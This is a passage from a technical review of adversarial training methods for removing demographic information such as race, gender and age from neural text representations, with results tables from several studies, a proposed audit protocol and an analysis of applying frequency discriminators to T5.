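Every dataset had equal numbers of examples in each of the four combinations of task label and group. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on either label, and knowing a tweet's sentiment doesn't help predict its author's race. The encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time and updates a single vector as it goes. The discriminator had one hidden layer of 300 units and used gradient reversal with λ = 1. The attacker had the same architecture as the discriminator and trained on the same tweets, which made its task hard because the encoder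 had already learned to hide the attribute in them.

| Task and hidden attribute | Attacker, no discriminator | Attacker, with discriminator | Task accuracy, no discriminator | Task accuracy, with discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% | 64.7% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% | 72.5% |

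The discriminator's accuracy ended near 50% in every case. For sentiment and race it was 49.0%, but the attacker reached 56.0% on the same vectors. Adversarial training reduced leakage, measured as the attacker's accuracy above 50%, from 14.5 points to 6.0. This was a reduction of more than half, compared with only about a sixth for gender.

On 166,000 tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training, the attacker's accuracy on race rose to 59.7%. The encoder had not merely memorised how to hide race in its training tweets, because an attacker confined to those tweets reached about 62%, which is also above chance.

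*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports the same pattern in another field. A logistic regression trained afterwards still recovered the hidden attributes, though usually less well as λ increased.

Real data are rarely balanced, so Elazar and Goldberg also built a skewed version of the sentiment data, in which each sentiment had an 80:20 split between the groups. The attacker still trained and tested on balanced tweets, because otherwise it could have predicted race well from sentiment alone. Its accuracy was 73.5% without a discriminator and 60.6% with one.

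### Larger discriminators, larger λ and ensembles

If the discriminator misses information, the obvious remedy is a stronger one. Elazar and Goldberg tried more hidden units, larger values of λ, and ensembles of discriminators that differed only in their random starting values. The table gives leakage in points, counting attacker accuracy below 50% the same as accuracy equally far above it. The race column is for the sentiment task, and the other columns are for the mentions task.

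| Setting | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discriminator | 14.5 | 10.1 | 9.4 |
| One discriminator, 300 units, λ = 1 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| 500 units | 6.7 | 8.1 | 4.3 |
| 8,000 units | 7.1 | 5.4 | 9.8 |
| λ = 1.5 | 7.4 | 4.9 | 6.8 |
| λ = 3 | 10.2 | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| λ = 5 | Task not learned | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| Two discriminators | 7.4 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| Five discriminators | 4.8 | 4.1 | 5.7 |

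Five discriminators beat the default in all three columns, but no setting reached zero leakage. A discriminator with 8,000 units gave the second-lowest leakage for gender among the single discriminators shown, but for age it did slightly worse than no discriminator. The finer rankings are weak evidence because each figure seems to come from a single training run, and the differences in the age column look like ordinary variation between runs.

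Training failures limit this approach. With λ = 5, the sentiment model never rose above 50% on its own task. With five discriminators, it stayed at chance for five epochs before learning, and with ten it never learned. Elazar and Goldberg sum the discriminators' losses, so five of them at λ = 1 can push the encoder up to five times as hard as one, which may be why large ensembles and large values of λ fail in similar ways. On the skewed data, leakage was 10.6 points with the default discriminator, 13.8 to 19.4 with larger ones, 20.8 with two discriminators and 8.6 with five. Restarting the discriminator at intervals, adding layers and adding dropout did not help.

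To locate the leak, they also combined the word embeddings of one encoder with the LSTM of another. The attacker reached 59.3% with untreated embeddings and a treated LSTM, and 67.8% with treated embeddings and an untreated LSTM. Most of the leakage therefore came from the LSTM, which suggests that a discriminator on the embedding table alone, as in FRAGE, would leave much of the group information in the hidden states.

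### The residue in rare words

Elazar and Goldberg suspected that rare words accounted for some of the remaining group information. They repeated the sentiment and race experiment with ten random seeds, trained ten attackers, and looked for tweets that at least nine of them classified correctly. They found 776 in a set of about 10,000, whereas independent random guessing would give about 107. Many of these tweets contained distinctive words or spellings, such as "Naw" and "Bestfrand".

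They then compared the words in consistently identified tweets with those in tweets on which the attackers split evenly, excluding words that occurred in both. Words from the identifiable tweets were rarer in the training data, and the difference was highly significant. They attribute this to rare words strongly tied to one group receiving too few updates for adversarial training to remove the group information. The encoder learns to remove a word's group information only from texts that contain that word.

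This hypothesis has some support, but unusual spellings are both rare and closely tied to dialect, so they would be the best clues for an attacker even if training had removed group information from every word equally well. The comparison may also be biased toward this result. There were probably more evenly split tweets than identifiable ones. If so, a word had to be rarer to be absent from the larger set, and the words found only in identifiable tweets would be rarer for that reason alone. A more direct test would show the discriminator the same rare words more often and check whether their leakage falls.

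If the hypothesis is right, the method works least well for the people it is supposed to help. If the fine-tuning data had the same 78-to-1 ratio of "James" to "Jamal" as BERT's training text, the encoder would get 78 reversed gradients from texts about a James for each one from a text about a Jamal. The remaining group information would be concentrated in rare names, which make up a small share of running text, so average leakage could look low.

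FRAGE suggests a possible remedy, because its discriminator trains on the vocabulary instead of running text. A group discriminator could similarly train on every name equally often, however rare the name is in the task data.

### Does the leakage extend to new people?

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up that Elazar co-authored, casts doubt on part of the 2018 result. The researchers repeated the gender and age experiments, then tested the trained attackers on other data. After adversarial training, the gender attacker reached 53.7% on held-out tweets from the original collection, 52.6% on tweets by 100 new authors, and about 50% or less on blogs, hotel reviews and other social media. Attackers for the model without adversarial training also mostly failed to transfer. For example, its age attacker fell from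 67.9% on the original collection to about 51% elsewhere.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that the attackers had learned chance patterns in one sample, which would not bias decisions about anyone else. This is quite plausible with only 436 authors, since a few hobbyists who all happen to be over 35 would be enough to create such a pattern.

But they tested attackers trained on tweets and did not train new ones on blogs. When these attackers fail on blogs, it shows that the patterns they learned on tweets do not hold there, but an attacker trained on blogs might still find a different pattern. The one exception was the age attacker for the adversarially trained model, which reached 55.1% on blogs. The blog test did not cover race, where the labels cover far more authors and dialect is a more stable clue, so the race results still stand as evidence of leakage.

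### Making discriminators look for different things

Discriminators that differ only in their starting values may all learn the same clue. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, added a penalty for this:

$$L_{\text{diff}} = \lambda_{\text{diff}} \sum_{i \neq j} \lVert A_i^{\top} A_j \rVert_F^2$$

Here $A_i$ is the matrix of discriminator $i$'s hidden values for a batch, with one row per text. Each entry of $A_i^{\top} A_j$ measures how strongly the values of a hidden unit in discriminator $i$ align with those of a unit in discriminator $j$ across the batch, and the penalty sums the squares of these entries. It is zero when the two sets of units are orthogonal. It also falls if all the hidden values shrink, so giving the penalty too much weight leaves discriminators that detect very little.

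The experiment used tweets with the same kind of 80:20 skew and a balanced test set. The encoder was DeepMoji, a network trained on more than a billion tweets to predict emojis, which was kept frozen with two trainable layers on top. The table shows averages over ten seeds. The gap column is the difference between the groups in how often the model correctly classifies tweets labelled positive, which is zero under equal opportunity.

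| Training | Task accuracy | Gap, in points | Attacker on hidden layer | Attacker on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discriminator | 71.6% | 31.8 | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| One discriminator | 74.3% | 13.0 | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| Three discriminators | 74.1% | 12.0 | 85.3% | 63.2% |
| Three with the penalty | 74.5% | 8.4 | 84.5% | 61.1% |

The penalty cut the gap from 12.0 to 8.4 points and roughly halved its variation between seeds. Accuracy also rose, because a model that had learned the skew between race and sentiment would make mistakes on a balanced test.

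None of the discriminators removed much information about race from the hidden layer, and a linear attacker could still predict race from it with about 85% accuracy. Han and colleagues attribute this to the frozen encoder and suggest fine-tuning it with the adversarial loss. They may be right, although the two trainable layers could in principle have discarded the information. The discriminators also had a tenth of the main model's learning rate, so it is more likely that they lagged behind changes in the main model.

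A model can make much fairer decisions while its hidden layer leaks almost as much group information as before. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2021) argue in *Dynamically Disentangling Social Bias from Task-Oriented Representations with Adversarial Attack* that some of this information always remains, and that training should focus on stopping the task from using it rather than on removing it. Their method finds the small change to the word embeddings that most confuses a group classifier, then trains the task on the changed embeddings. Whether this is good enough depends on who can see the hidden-layer vectors. If a company stores them or passes them on, the group information they contain matters even if the original task ignores it.

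### Adversarial scrubbing

Another approach adds a separate part to do the removal. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, put a two-layer network, the scrubber, between BERT and the task head. The encoder, scrubber and task head together minimise

$$L_{\text{task}} - \lambda_1 H(d) + \lambda_2\, \delta(d)$$

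where $d$ is the discriminator's prediction, $H(d)$ is its entropy and $\delta(d)$ is roughly the probability it gives to the correct group. The entropy term is equivalent to the uniform loss of Roy and Boddeti. With two groups, the δ term led to the inverted predictions described earlier, so they used it only for a dataset with three gender labels.

The next table compares their leakage with that of the five-discriminator ensemble, on tweets from the same two collections.

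| Model | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no discriminator | 14.5 | 10.1 | 9.4 |
| LSTM, five discriminators | 4.8 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| BERT, no discriminator | 31.2 | 18.5 | 10.1 |
| BERT with scrubber | 8.2 | 0.8 | 4.7 |

BERT leaked more to begin with. The scrubber removed about three-quarters of the race leakage, but sentiment accuracy fell by 3.5 points. The remaining leakage was still higher than the LSTM ensemble's. For gender and age, task accuracy hardly changed.

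They also measured description length, the number of bits needed to send the group labels to someone who has the vectors and learns to predict the labels as they arrive. It is higher for an attacker that needs a hundred thousand examples than for one that succeeds after a hundred, even if both end with the same accuracy. For race, the description length rose from 176.2 to 290.6, so the remaining information had become harder to extract.

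A discriminator for one attribute also helped hide the other. On tweets with both labels, attackers scored 66.5 for age and 69.3 for gender on F1, an accuracy measure on which guessing gives 50. An age discriminator reduced the scores to 61.5 for age and 62.6 for gender, and a gender discriminator reduced them to 60.6 and 64.2. Each attribute was hidden slightly better by the other attribute's discriminator than by its own. Using both discriminators reduced the scores to 53.8 and 54.4, with no loss on the task.

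### An audit protocol

These results suggest a procedure for checking a model after adversarial training:

1. Freeze the exact version of the model that will go into use, and audit the exact vector that other software will receive. Liu and colleagues applied gradient reversal to Llama-3.1-8B, a language model that they were training to summarise hospital notes. With five equally common race labels, an attacker on the vector of the last input token scored 20.3%, where guessing gives 20%. On the average of all the token vectors, attackers on the same model scored 27% to 32%. After 800 more training steps, the score on the last token was back up to about 23%.
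2. Test on people, names and texts that neither the encoder nor the attacker has trained on. If possible, include a second source of text, and train a new attacker there as well as moving the old one across.
3. Balance the groups within each frequency band. If 80% of the people with rare names belong to one group, an attacker can score 80% on them by always naming that group.
4. Train several kinds of attacker. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, for example, used logistic regression, boosted trees and three neural networks. Pick the best on validation data and report its accuracy on separate test data, since the highest of many test scores will be too high by luck.
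5. Report leakage for common, middling and rare names separately. Train an attacker on the rare names alone too, because one trained on everything may see too few of them to learn their clues.
6. Repeat the whole procedure with at least five random seeds, retraining the encoder each time. New attackers on a single encoder show only how much the attackers vary.
7. Compare the results with chance and with an untreated model trained for the same number of steps. Shuffling the group labels and rerunning the attacker, as Barrett and colleagues did, checks that chance really is where it should be.

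Comparing the results with those from an untreated model can change the conclusion. In the hospital study, attackers got 23.0% and 21.9% on a model trained for 2,000 steps without adversarial pressure, and 22.7% and 22.8% on one trained for the same number of steps with λ = 0.02. Adversarial training had made no clear difference by then, although the earlier checkpoint appeared to contain almost no group information.

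### A worked audit

The figures below are invented. They describe a résumé screener and two groups that are equal in size in every band. Each cell is an attacker's accuracy averaged over five seeds.

| Names | Share of résumés | Untreated model, neural attacker | Treated model, linear attacker | Treated model, neural attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 80% | 70% | 50% | 51% |
| Middling | 15% | 72% | 52% | 56% |
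| Rare | 5% | 76% | 58% | 71% |
| All | 100% | 70.6% | 50.7% | 52.8% |

In the bottom row, overall leakage fell from 20.6 points to 2.8. For rare names, it fell only from 26 points to 21, which has little effect on the overall figure because only one résumé in 20 has a rare name. A linear attacker finds almost nothing, but it misses most of the remaining leakage, and a task head with a hidden layer could use information that a linear attacker can't read.

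The next check is how many names the 71% is based on. Suppose the rare band has 1,000 résumés. If they were independent, the 95% interval would be about 68% to 74%, and the treatment would seem to have helped a little. But if there are only 50 names with 20 résumés each, and the attacker gives nearly the same answer for every résumé with the same name, the effective sample size is closer to 50. The interval is then about 58% to 84%. That still rules out chance, but it includes the untreated model's 76%, so the audit can't show that the treatment did anything for people with rare names. Adding résumés with the same 50 names would not help much, so the auditors need more rare names, and the discriminator probably does too.

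## Adding the objective to T5 and other models trained on several tasks

Most of the experiments described so far used a discriminator on one encoder trained for one task. T5 also has a decoder, and developers often train it on several tasks at once, so there are more places to attach a discriminator and its loss competes with more task losses. No published study seems to have trained a frequency discriminator on T5. The nearest evidence comes from group discriminators on a T5 recommender, removable modules in BERT, and a text-rewriting model whose English output degraded severely under gradient reversal.

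### Where to attach the discriminator

Gong and colleagues attached theirs to the embedding table. T5 also uses this table to score output tokens, which creates the conflict described earlier between hiding frequency and predicting common words. Up to a fixed scale, the score of a candidate token $w$ is

$$\text{score}(w) = s \cdot e_w$$

where $s$ is the decoder's last hidden state and $e_w$ is the token's row in the table. T5 has no separate bias for each token in which to store how common it is. Common tokens need higher scores in most contexts, so their rows generally have to point more towards the average decoder state. A linear discriminator could use that average state as its weights and read off much of the frequency information. (T5 version 1.1, a later release, has a separate table for the output, which avoids most of this conflict.)

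A discriminator on the encoder's hidden states does not act on the output scores. T5's decoder can use the hidden state of every input token, but a simple discriminator needs a single vector for the whole text, so the implementer has to choose how to pool the hidden states.

Averaging all tokens dilutes the signal. If a résumé has 400 tokens and the groups differ only in the three tokens of the name, by a distance of 1, the averages differ by 0.0075. Each token also gets only 1/400 of the gradient. Signals can also cancel. Suppose the encoder adds a vector $v$ to the first token of a name and subtracts it from the second for group A, and does the reverse for group B. The average is the same for both groups, but the decoder can still distinguish them from the first token alone.

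Pooling only the name's tokens gives a stronger signal, but by the last layer every other token may have absorbed information from the name. In the hospital study described earlier, attackers found almost nothing in the last token and clearly more in the average of the tokens. It seems safer to have the discriminator make a prediction at every token, as Wang and colleagues did for frequency in BERT, or to give it an attention layer over all of them. The attacker should also use all the encoder's vectors, because the decoder does.

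The third option is to apply the discriminator to the decoder's states. When T5 classifies a text, the first decoder state determines which label it writes, so a discriminator there acts close to the decision. That may be enough for a résumé screener that only writes "accept" or "reject", but the encoder's vectors could still contain group information, which matters if other software uses them. This option works less well for longer outputs. During training, the decoder receives the earlier words of the correct answer as input, so once the answer includes a name, the decoder's states contain that name again. Removing it conflicts with writing the rest of the sentence.

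### Names made of common pieces

Suppose a name occurs 2,000 times in the training text and splits into two pieces, which occur 60,000 and 900,000 times. If the cutoff for "rare" is 10,000, both pieces count as common, and a discriminator on the embedding table can't tell that the name is rare. Relabelling the pieces as rare doesn't help, since the second occurs 898,000 times outside this name. The pieces are rare only in combination, and only the encoder's later states can represent that combination. A discriminator that uses whole-name counts and hidden states, as suggested earlier, avoids this problem.

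This still leaves the split itself, because the decoder has two positions to read instead of one and no loss on the vectors can change that. T5's tokeniser also uses different pieces for the start of a word and for its continuation, so the second piece shows that the name was split. Since Black-associated names split more often than equally common White-associated ones, some group information could survive even if the frequency information were gone. The discriminator may also learn to count pieces instead of estimating frequency, because counting is easier. Measuring its accuracy among names with the same number of pieces would show whether it does.

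Engineers could instead add whole names to the vocabulary, but each new token needs a new row in the embedding table, and a rare name's row would receive few training updates. An and Rudinger also caution that tracing unequal treatment to tokenisation would not by itself resolve the fairness concerns, although it might suggest technical solutions.

### How task losses compete with the adversarial loss

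With several tasks, the encoder and decoder minimise

$$\sum_t w_t L_t - \lambda L_{\text{disc}}$$

where $w_t$ is the weight of task $t$. In T5 this weight is mostly implicit, in the share of training examples that come from each task.

Suppose a model screens applications and drafts letters to the applicants. Screening shouldn't depend on an applicant's name, but the model has to use the name in a letter and perhaps choose a title such as Mr or Ms. For simplicity, assume that the tasks share only two parameters, each task has weight 1, and the gradients are as follows.

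| Loss | Gradient on the first parameter | Gradient on the second parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | −0.2 | −1 |
| Letters | −1 | −0.2 |
| Discriminator | −1 | 0 |

Raising the first parameter makes the group easier to detect and the letters much better. The combined gradient is (λ − 1.2, −1.2), and a training step moves the parameters in the opposite direction. The next table shows how much each loss changes per unit of step size.

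| λ | Screening loss | Letter loss | Discriminator loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.34 | −0.94 | −0.70 |
| 1.3 | −1.18 | −0.14 | +0.10 |
| 2 | −1.04 | +0.56 | +0.80 |
| 4 | −0.64 | +2.56 | +2.80 |

At λ = 4 the model removes group information quickly and still improves at screening, but its letters get worse fast. Removal begins only above λ = 1.2 and the letters deteriorate above 1.44, so only values between these work for everything. Tuning λ on screening alone would not reveal this limit, because any value from 0.2 to 5.2 removes group information and improves screening in that setting.

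Giving each task its own λ doesn't help in this example. Both tasks share all the parameters and the discriminator's gradient is the same for both, so only the sum of the two λs affects the update. Separate λs can help when the discriminator's gradient differs between the tasks' texts, or when each task has some parameters of its own. Doubling the weight of the letter task doesn't solve the problem either, because it moves the workable range to between 2.2 and 2.48, which is hardly wider.

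Another approach is to use projection to remove the part of the reversed gradient that would raise the letter loss. Here, that leaves less than 4% of the adversarial term's effect on the discriminator, because the two gradients point in nearly the same direction. In a real model with millions of shared parameters, the overlap is probably much smaller, so projection would preserve more of the effect. Logging the cosine between each task's gradient and the discriminator's during training is worthwhile, because a high cosine suggests that the task relies on the information being removed. No choice of loss weights will change that reliance. For such a task, it may be better to leave the information in, which requires a removal method that engineers can switch off.

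### UP5

*UP5* (Hua, Ge and colleagues, 2024) applies this kind of removal to P5, a recommender with a T5 backbone that takes a text request and outputs an item's ID. The request gives a user's ID and 100 candidate films in the direct task, and in the sequential task it lists the films the user has already watched and asks for the next one. Neither request mentions the user's gender, age or occupation.

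P5 had nonetheless picked up these attributes. Asking for them in handwritten prompts did not work, but a classifier could predict them from the hidden states of the tokens in the user's ID. (The pieces of an ID have the same problem as the pieces of a name, since other users' IDs contain them too. A discriminator on the embedding table would have had no row that belonged to one user.)

Hua and colleagues kept P5 frozen and trained two prompts, which are short sequences of vectors placed before the encoder's and decoder's inputs. The encoder prompt is meant to remove the attribute, and the decoder prompt to keep the recommendations accurate. A prompt of length five has about 92,000 parameters, roughly 0.08% as many as P5. The discriminator takes as input the average hidden state of the ID tokens, such as "user", "_" and "1". Hua and colleagues trained the prompts to minimize the recommendation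 loss minus λ times the discriminator's loss.

The table shows results for the sequential task on MovieLens-1M, a dataset of film ratings, and on a dataset of insurance purchases. AUC is the probability that the attacker scores a random member of a class above a random non-member, so 50% is chance level. Hit@1 is how often the model's first choice out of about 100 candidates is correct.

| Dataset and attribute | AUC, untreated P5 | AUC, with prompts | Hit@1, untreated P5 | Hit@1, with prompts |
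|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, gender | 74.71 | 54.19 | 30.34 | 26.82 |
| MovieLens, age | 67.40 | 52.91 | 30.34 | 31.23 |
| MovieLens, occupation | 56.50 | 50.00 | 30.34 | 31.66 |
| Insurance, marital status | 76.37 | 50.03 | 84.56 | 80.63 |
| Insurance, age | 56.92 | 51.23 | 84.56 | 82.08 |
| Insurance, occupation | 57.87 | 50.82 | 84.56 | 82.62 |

The prompts removed most of the measurable signal in every row. Hiding gender or marital status, the attributes that were easiest to recover, reduced accuracy the most. The method compares well with an earlier one for recommenders that aren't language models. Hiding gender with that earlier method left the AUC at 58% to 60% and lowered hit@1 by 7.5 points on one such model and 5.8 on another, compared with 3.5 here.

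The AUC figures describe only the average of the ID tokens, the vector from which the prompts were trained to remove gender information. In the sequential task, the request also contains the user's viewing history, and films are fairly good evidence of gender. The decoder can attend directly to the hidden states of the film tokens, so an AUC near 50% on the ID tokens does not show that the recommendations are independent of gender.

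The MovieLens AUCs are also identical to two decimal places for the direct and sequential tasks, both before and after treatment. T5's encoder lets each token draw on the whole request, and the two requests are very different, so separate measurements would be unlikely to agree this exactly. The researchers probably reported one measurement for both tasks. For the direct task on the insurance data, the results for age and occupation match those for untreated P5 in every column, which suggests that the prompts made no difference there or that the researchers didn't apply them. The AUCs for age and occupation were already close to chance, at 50.09 and 53.28.

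Another concern is that the training procedure updates the discriminator too rarely. In the printed algorithm, each batch updates the prompts 10 or 20 times on the combined loss, but only every twentieth batch updates the discriminator, the same number of times. With 10 steps per batch, the prompts get 200 adversarial updates and 10 more on recommendation alone for every 10 discriminator updates. This is nearly the opposite of the usual advice to keep the discriminator ahead, and a discriminator this far behind is easy to evade. The actual code may differ, but results from this schedule need to be tested with a freshly trained attacker, of the kind Elazar and Goldberg used, more than most results do.

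Hua and colleagues also tried a weaker discriminator, which used its own learned prompts to extract the attribute. After they trained the model against it, the discriminator predicted marital status no better than chance (an AUC of about 50%), but an ordinary classifier still recovered a substantial signal from the same model.

In that experiment, longer prompts removed more of the information the classifier could find. In the main experiments, Hua and colleagues tried prompt lengths of 5, 15 and 30 and λ values of 1, 5, 10 and 100. They recommend choosing both carefully to balance fairness against recommendation quality. A λ of 10 or 100 would probably ruin a model whose encoder was free to change, since λ = 5 was enough to stop Elazar and Goldberg's sentiment model from learning. A short prompt in front of a frozen model can presumably do less damage, and the extra updates on recommendation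 alone can repair some of it.

### Whether the added prompts explain the gains

Hiding age or occupation raised hit@1 on MovieLens by about one point. Some of this may be noise. MovieLens-1M has 6,040 users with one test film each, so the standard error of a score near 30% is about 0.6 points. But there is also reason to expect a gain, because the prompts are new parameters trained on the recommendation loss as well as the adversarial one. Prompts trained for recommendation alone might have raised hit@1 by more.

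Training identical prompts for the same number of steps with λ = 0 would separate the effect of removal from the benefit of extra training. Hua and colleagues report no such control, so the table shows only the combined effect. If prompts with λ = 0 scored 33% on MovieLens, hiding gender would have lowered the score by about 6 points instead of 3.5, and hiding age would have lowered it by nearly 2 points instead of raising it slightly.

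Other results in the paper make this explanation more plausible. Hua and colleagues combine the prompts with an attention layer to hide several attributes at once. This layer has about 3 million parameters, more than 30 times as many as a short prompt.

| MovieLens, direct task | Hit@1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated P5 | 20.57 | 74.71 for gender |
| Gender hidden | 16.38 | 54.19 |
| Gender and age hidden | 16.33 | 54.22 on average |
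| Gender and occupation hidden | 18.67 | 52.10 on average |
| All three hidden | 20.18 | 53.21 on average |

Hiding gender alone reduced recommendation performance by 4.2 points, while hiding gender, age and occupation together reduced it by 0.4. The smaller drop is hard to explain unless the larger module improved the recommendations for other reasons or removed less of the gender signal. The average AUC of 53.21% doesn't rule out the second possibility, because gender would be at 59.6% if age and occupation were both at 50%. Letting the vectors within a prompt attend to one another improved recommendations on the insurance data without lowering the AUC any further.

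*Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters* (Cui, Wang and Ning, 2026) reports a similar pattern with a method without a discriminator. The untreated recommender had a hit@1 of 58.03 on the sequential MovieLens task. Hiding gender alone reduced this to 39.69, but hiding all three attributes reduced it only to 56.08. The method for hiding several attributes includes an adapter that trains on the recommendation task.

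They also describe UP5's adversarial training as unstable and sensitive to its settings. That is plausible, but they did not run UP5 themselves and took its scores from the original study. Their own model uses a different backbone, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, so its higher hit@1 is not evidence that their removal method is better.

The final version of Hua and colleagues' paper, published in March 2024, adds results for OpenLlama-3B, a decoder-only model. On the sequential MovieLens task, hiding gender lowered the AUC from 73.39 to 54.38 and hit@1 from 33.70 to 31.72. On the insurance data, hiding marital status lowered the AUC from 61.89 to 50.23 and hit@1 from 84.17 to 82.33. The removal therefore seems to carry over to a decoder-only model, but the gains in hit@1 do not, since hiding an attribute never raised hit@1 above the untreated score. Like the T5 experiments, these lack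 a control with λ = 0.

### Separate modules for separate attributes

Kumar, Lesota and colleagues (2023), in *Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion*, take the idea of switchable removal further with a method called DAM. They give the example of a search engine, which should ignore gender for a query like "how to become CEO?" but needs it for one about early symptoms of pregnancy. DAM adds adapters, which are small trainable networks, to a frozen BERT, and training has three stages:

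1. A task adapter trains on the task loss.
2. One debiasing adapter for each protected attribute trains on the reversed gradient from that attribute's discriminator, without the task loss.
3. All the adapters are then frozen, and a fusion layer learns how to combine their outputs, using the task loss and all the discriminators together.

Each attribute has its own reversal factor, which serves as λ. Using the task adapter's output without the fusion layer restores the original behaviour.

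The most relevant experiment used about 200,000 tweets and the mention task described earlier, and trained the model to hide both gender and age. The figures below are averages over three runs with BERT-Base. Attacker accuracy is balanced across classes, so guessing gives 50% for gender and 20% for the five age groups.

| Training | Task accuracy | Gender attacker | Age attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
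| Whole model, nothing hidden | 92.17% | 71.10% | 42.29% |
| Whole model, gender hidden | 92.80% | 53.80% | 26.92% |
| Whole model, age hidden | 93.79% | 56.26% | 21.89% |
| Whole model, both hidden | 92.39% | 51.96% | 27.43% |
| One adapter, nothing hidden | 92.34% | 70.00% | 42.93% |
| One adapter, both hidden | 89.91% | 52.92% | 21.79% |
| DAM, both hidden | 92.44% | 51.58% | 21.95% |

Age was harder to hide when the whole model trained against both discriminators than when it trained against the age discriminator alone (27.43% against 21.89%). Kumar and colleagues describe this as catastrophic forgetting, the loss of one skill while a network learns another, and say that joint training could not remove age. That last claim seems too strong, since leakage for age still fell from 22.3 points to 7.4. The three runs also had a standard deviation of 5.4 points, so one bad run could account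 for much of the difference between the two setups. Since the two discriminators trained at the same time, "competition" may describe the problem better than "forgetting".

The single adapter was also trained on all the objectives at once, and it hid both attributes about as well as DAM did. However, its task accuracy fell by 2.4 points, while DAM's did not fall. So joint training does not always weaken the removal of an attribute. In BERT-Mini, a much smaller model, joint training of the whole model mainly hurt the removal of gender. The gender attacker scored 59.13%, compared with 54.60% when gender was the only target and 53.28% with DAM. Which objective suffers appears to depend on the model, which is a good reason to report every task and attribute separately.

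When there was only one attribute to hide, DAM was not much better at removing it than adversarially training the whole model. With BERT-Base trained to predict occupations from biographies, the attacker predicted gender with 58.93% accuracy after DAM and 58.35% after ordinary adversarial training. On tweets labelled for hate speech, DAM reduced the attacker's accuracy at predicting race, which Kumar and colleagues had labelled from dialect, from 95.87% to 73.54%, so a lot of race information still leaked. DAM's practical benefits with a single attribute are that it trains about a quarter as many parameters and that engineers can turn it off.

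None of these experiments had more than one task. A T5 version could share the debiasing adapters across tasks but give each task its own adapter and fusion layer. These would provide the task-specific parameters that separate values of λ require. It is unknown whether a debiasing adapter trained on one task's texts would still work on another's.

### Gradient reversal in a model that writes text

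UP5 and DAM have short outputs, an item's ID or a class. Mukherjee, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Text Detoxification as Style Transfer in English and Hindi*, used gradient reversal in a model that writes whole sentences. They trained mBART, a multilingual encoder-decoder model, to rewrite toxic comments politely. In one version, a discriminator classified inputs as toxic or non-toxic from the encoder's states. They hoped gradient reversal would give toxic and polite sentences with the same meaning similar representations.

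The table gives results for English, where BLEU and content similarity both measure how much of the input the output preserves.

| Training | Outputs classified as non-toxic | BLEU | Content similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting only | 67.4% | 43.1 | 76.8 |
| With a toxicity classifier, no reversal | 64.0% | 43.7 | 75.6 |
| With gradient reversal | 95.6% | 0.2 | 16.3 |

Gradient reversal gave the highest detoxification score of any English system in the study, but its outputs were almost unrelated to the inputs. Unrelated text is usually not toxic, so it passes the classifier. A group discriminator on T5 could fail in the same way and look just as successful if engineers measured only how much group information an attacker could recover.

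The conflict between the losses may have been unusually severe, because a model that rewrites toxic phrases has to distinguish them from non-toxic ones. But gradient reversal may not fully explain the English result. With the same method in Hindi, BLEU fell only from 39.6 to 36.2. A multilingual T5 model that Mukherjee and colleagues trained for comparison on the Hindi data, with no discriminator, scored a BLEU of 1.2 while 99.6% of its outputs passed as non-toxic. Each language had only 508 training examples, so some of these models may have failed to learn the task. The English result is therefore useful as a warning of what such a failure looks like, but is weaker evidence of how often gradient reversal causes it.

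### What a frequency discriminator on T5 could look like

The proposal to combine these parts into a frequency discriminator for T5 is inferred from separate experiments on other models and labels. A first test could keep T5 frozen and add prompts or adapters to the encoder. The discriminator could attend to all the encoder's states and predict the logarithm of a whole name's count. Wolfe and Caliskan's name counts for T5's training text could provide the training targets. The training data should include each task that the finished model will perform, and λ should be low enough that performance stays acceptable on the task most sensitive to it.

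Two controls would make the result much easier to interpret. The first is the same module trained with λ = 0; UP5 lacks this control. The second keeps λ unchanged but shuffles the frequency labels among the names, so the discriminator has no real pattern to learn. Any improvement that also appears with shuffled labels comes from the noise that adversarial training adds rather than from removing frequency information.

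It is unclear whether a small module could remove this information. The gender signal in UP5 concerned users whose IDs meant nothing to T5 before it was trained as the recommender P5, so P5 must have learned the signal from one dataset. T5 learns about word frequency throughout pre-training, which affects the model from the embedding table to the output scores. Prompts that can hide the gender signal may not be able to hide frequency information, and engineers might have to train the whole encoder, with more risk to every task that shares it.

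## Measuring the effect on disparities and the cost in task performance

An employer who hides group information from a screener wants to know whether the screener's decisions have become more equal and how many good candidates it now misses. Measuring how much group information remains doesn't answer either question. Removing all of it guarantees one kind of equality, with a minimum loss in task performance that depends on how much the groups' qualification rates differ.

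### What complete removal guarantees

Suppose the representation $Z$ is independent of the group $S$, so that every value of $Z$ is equally common in both groups. A decision rule $h$ shortlists some values and rejects the rest. The values it shortlists are then equally common in both groups too:

$$P(h(Z)=1 \mid S=0) = P(h(Z)=1 \mid S=1) \quad \text{for every } h$$

This is demographic parity, and it holds for any later use of the representation. *FairITR* (2026) applies a discriminator to rules that choose treatments for individuals. It proves the same result for the global optimum of the adversarial game, which real training may not reach.

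Partial removal gives a weaker guarantee. The largest gap in shortlisting rates that any rule could produce is the total variation distance between the two groups' representations, which is 0 when they have the same distribution and 1 when they never overlap. When the groups are the same size, the best possible attacker's accuracy is 50% plus half that distance, so if its leakage is 5 points above chance, the gap cannot exceed 10 points. An actual attacker may be less accurate than this, so the gap could be more than twice its measured leakage.

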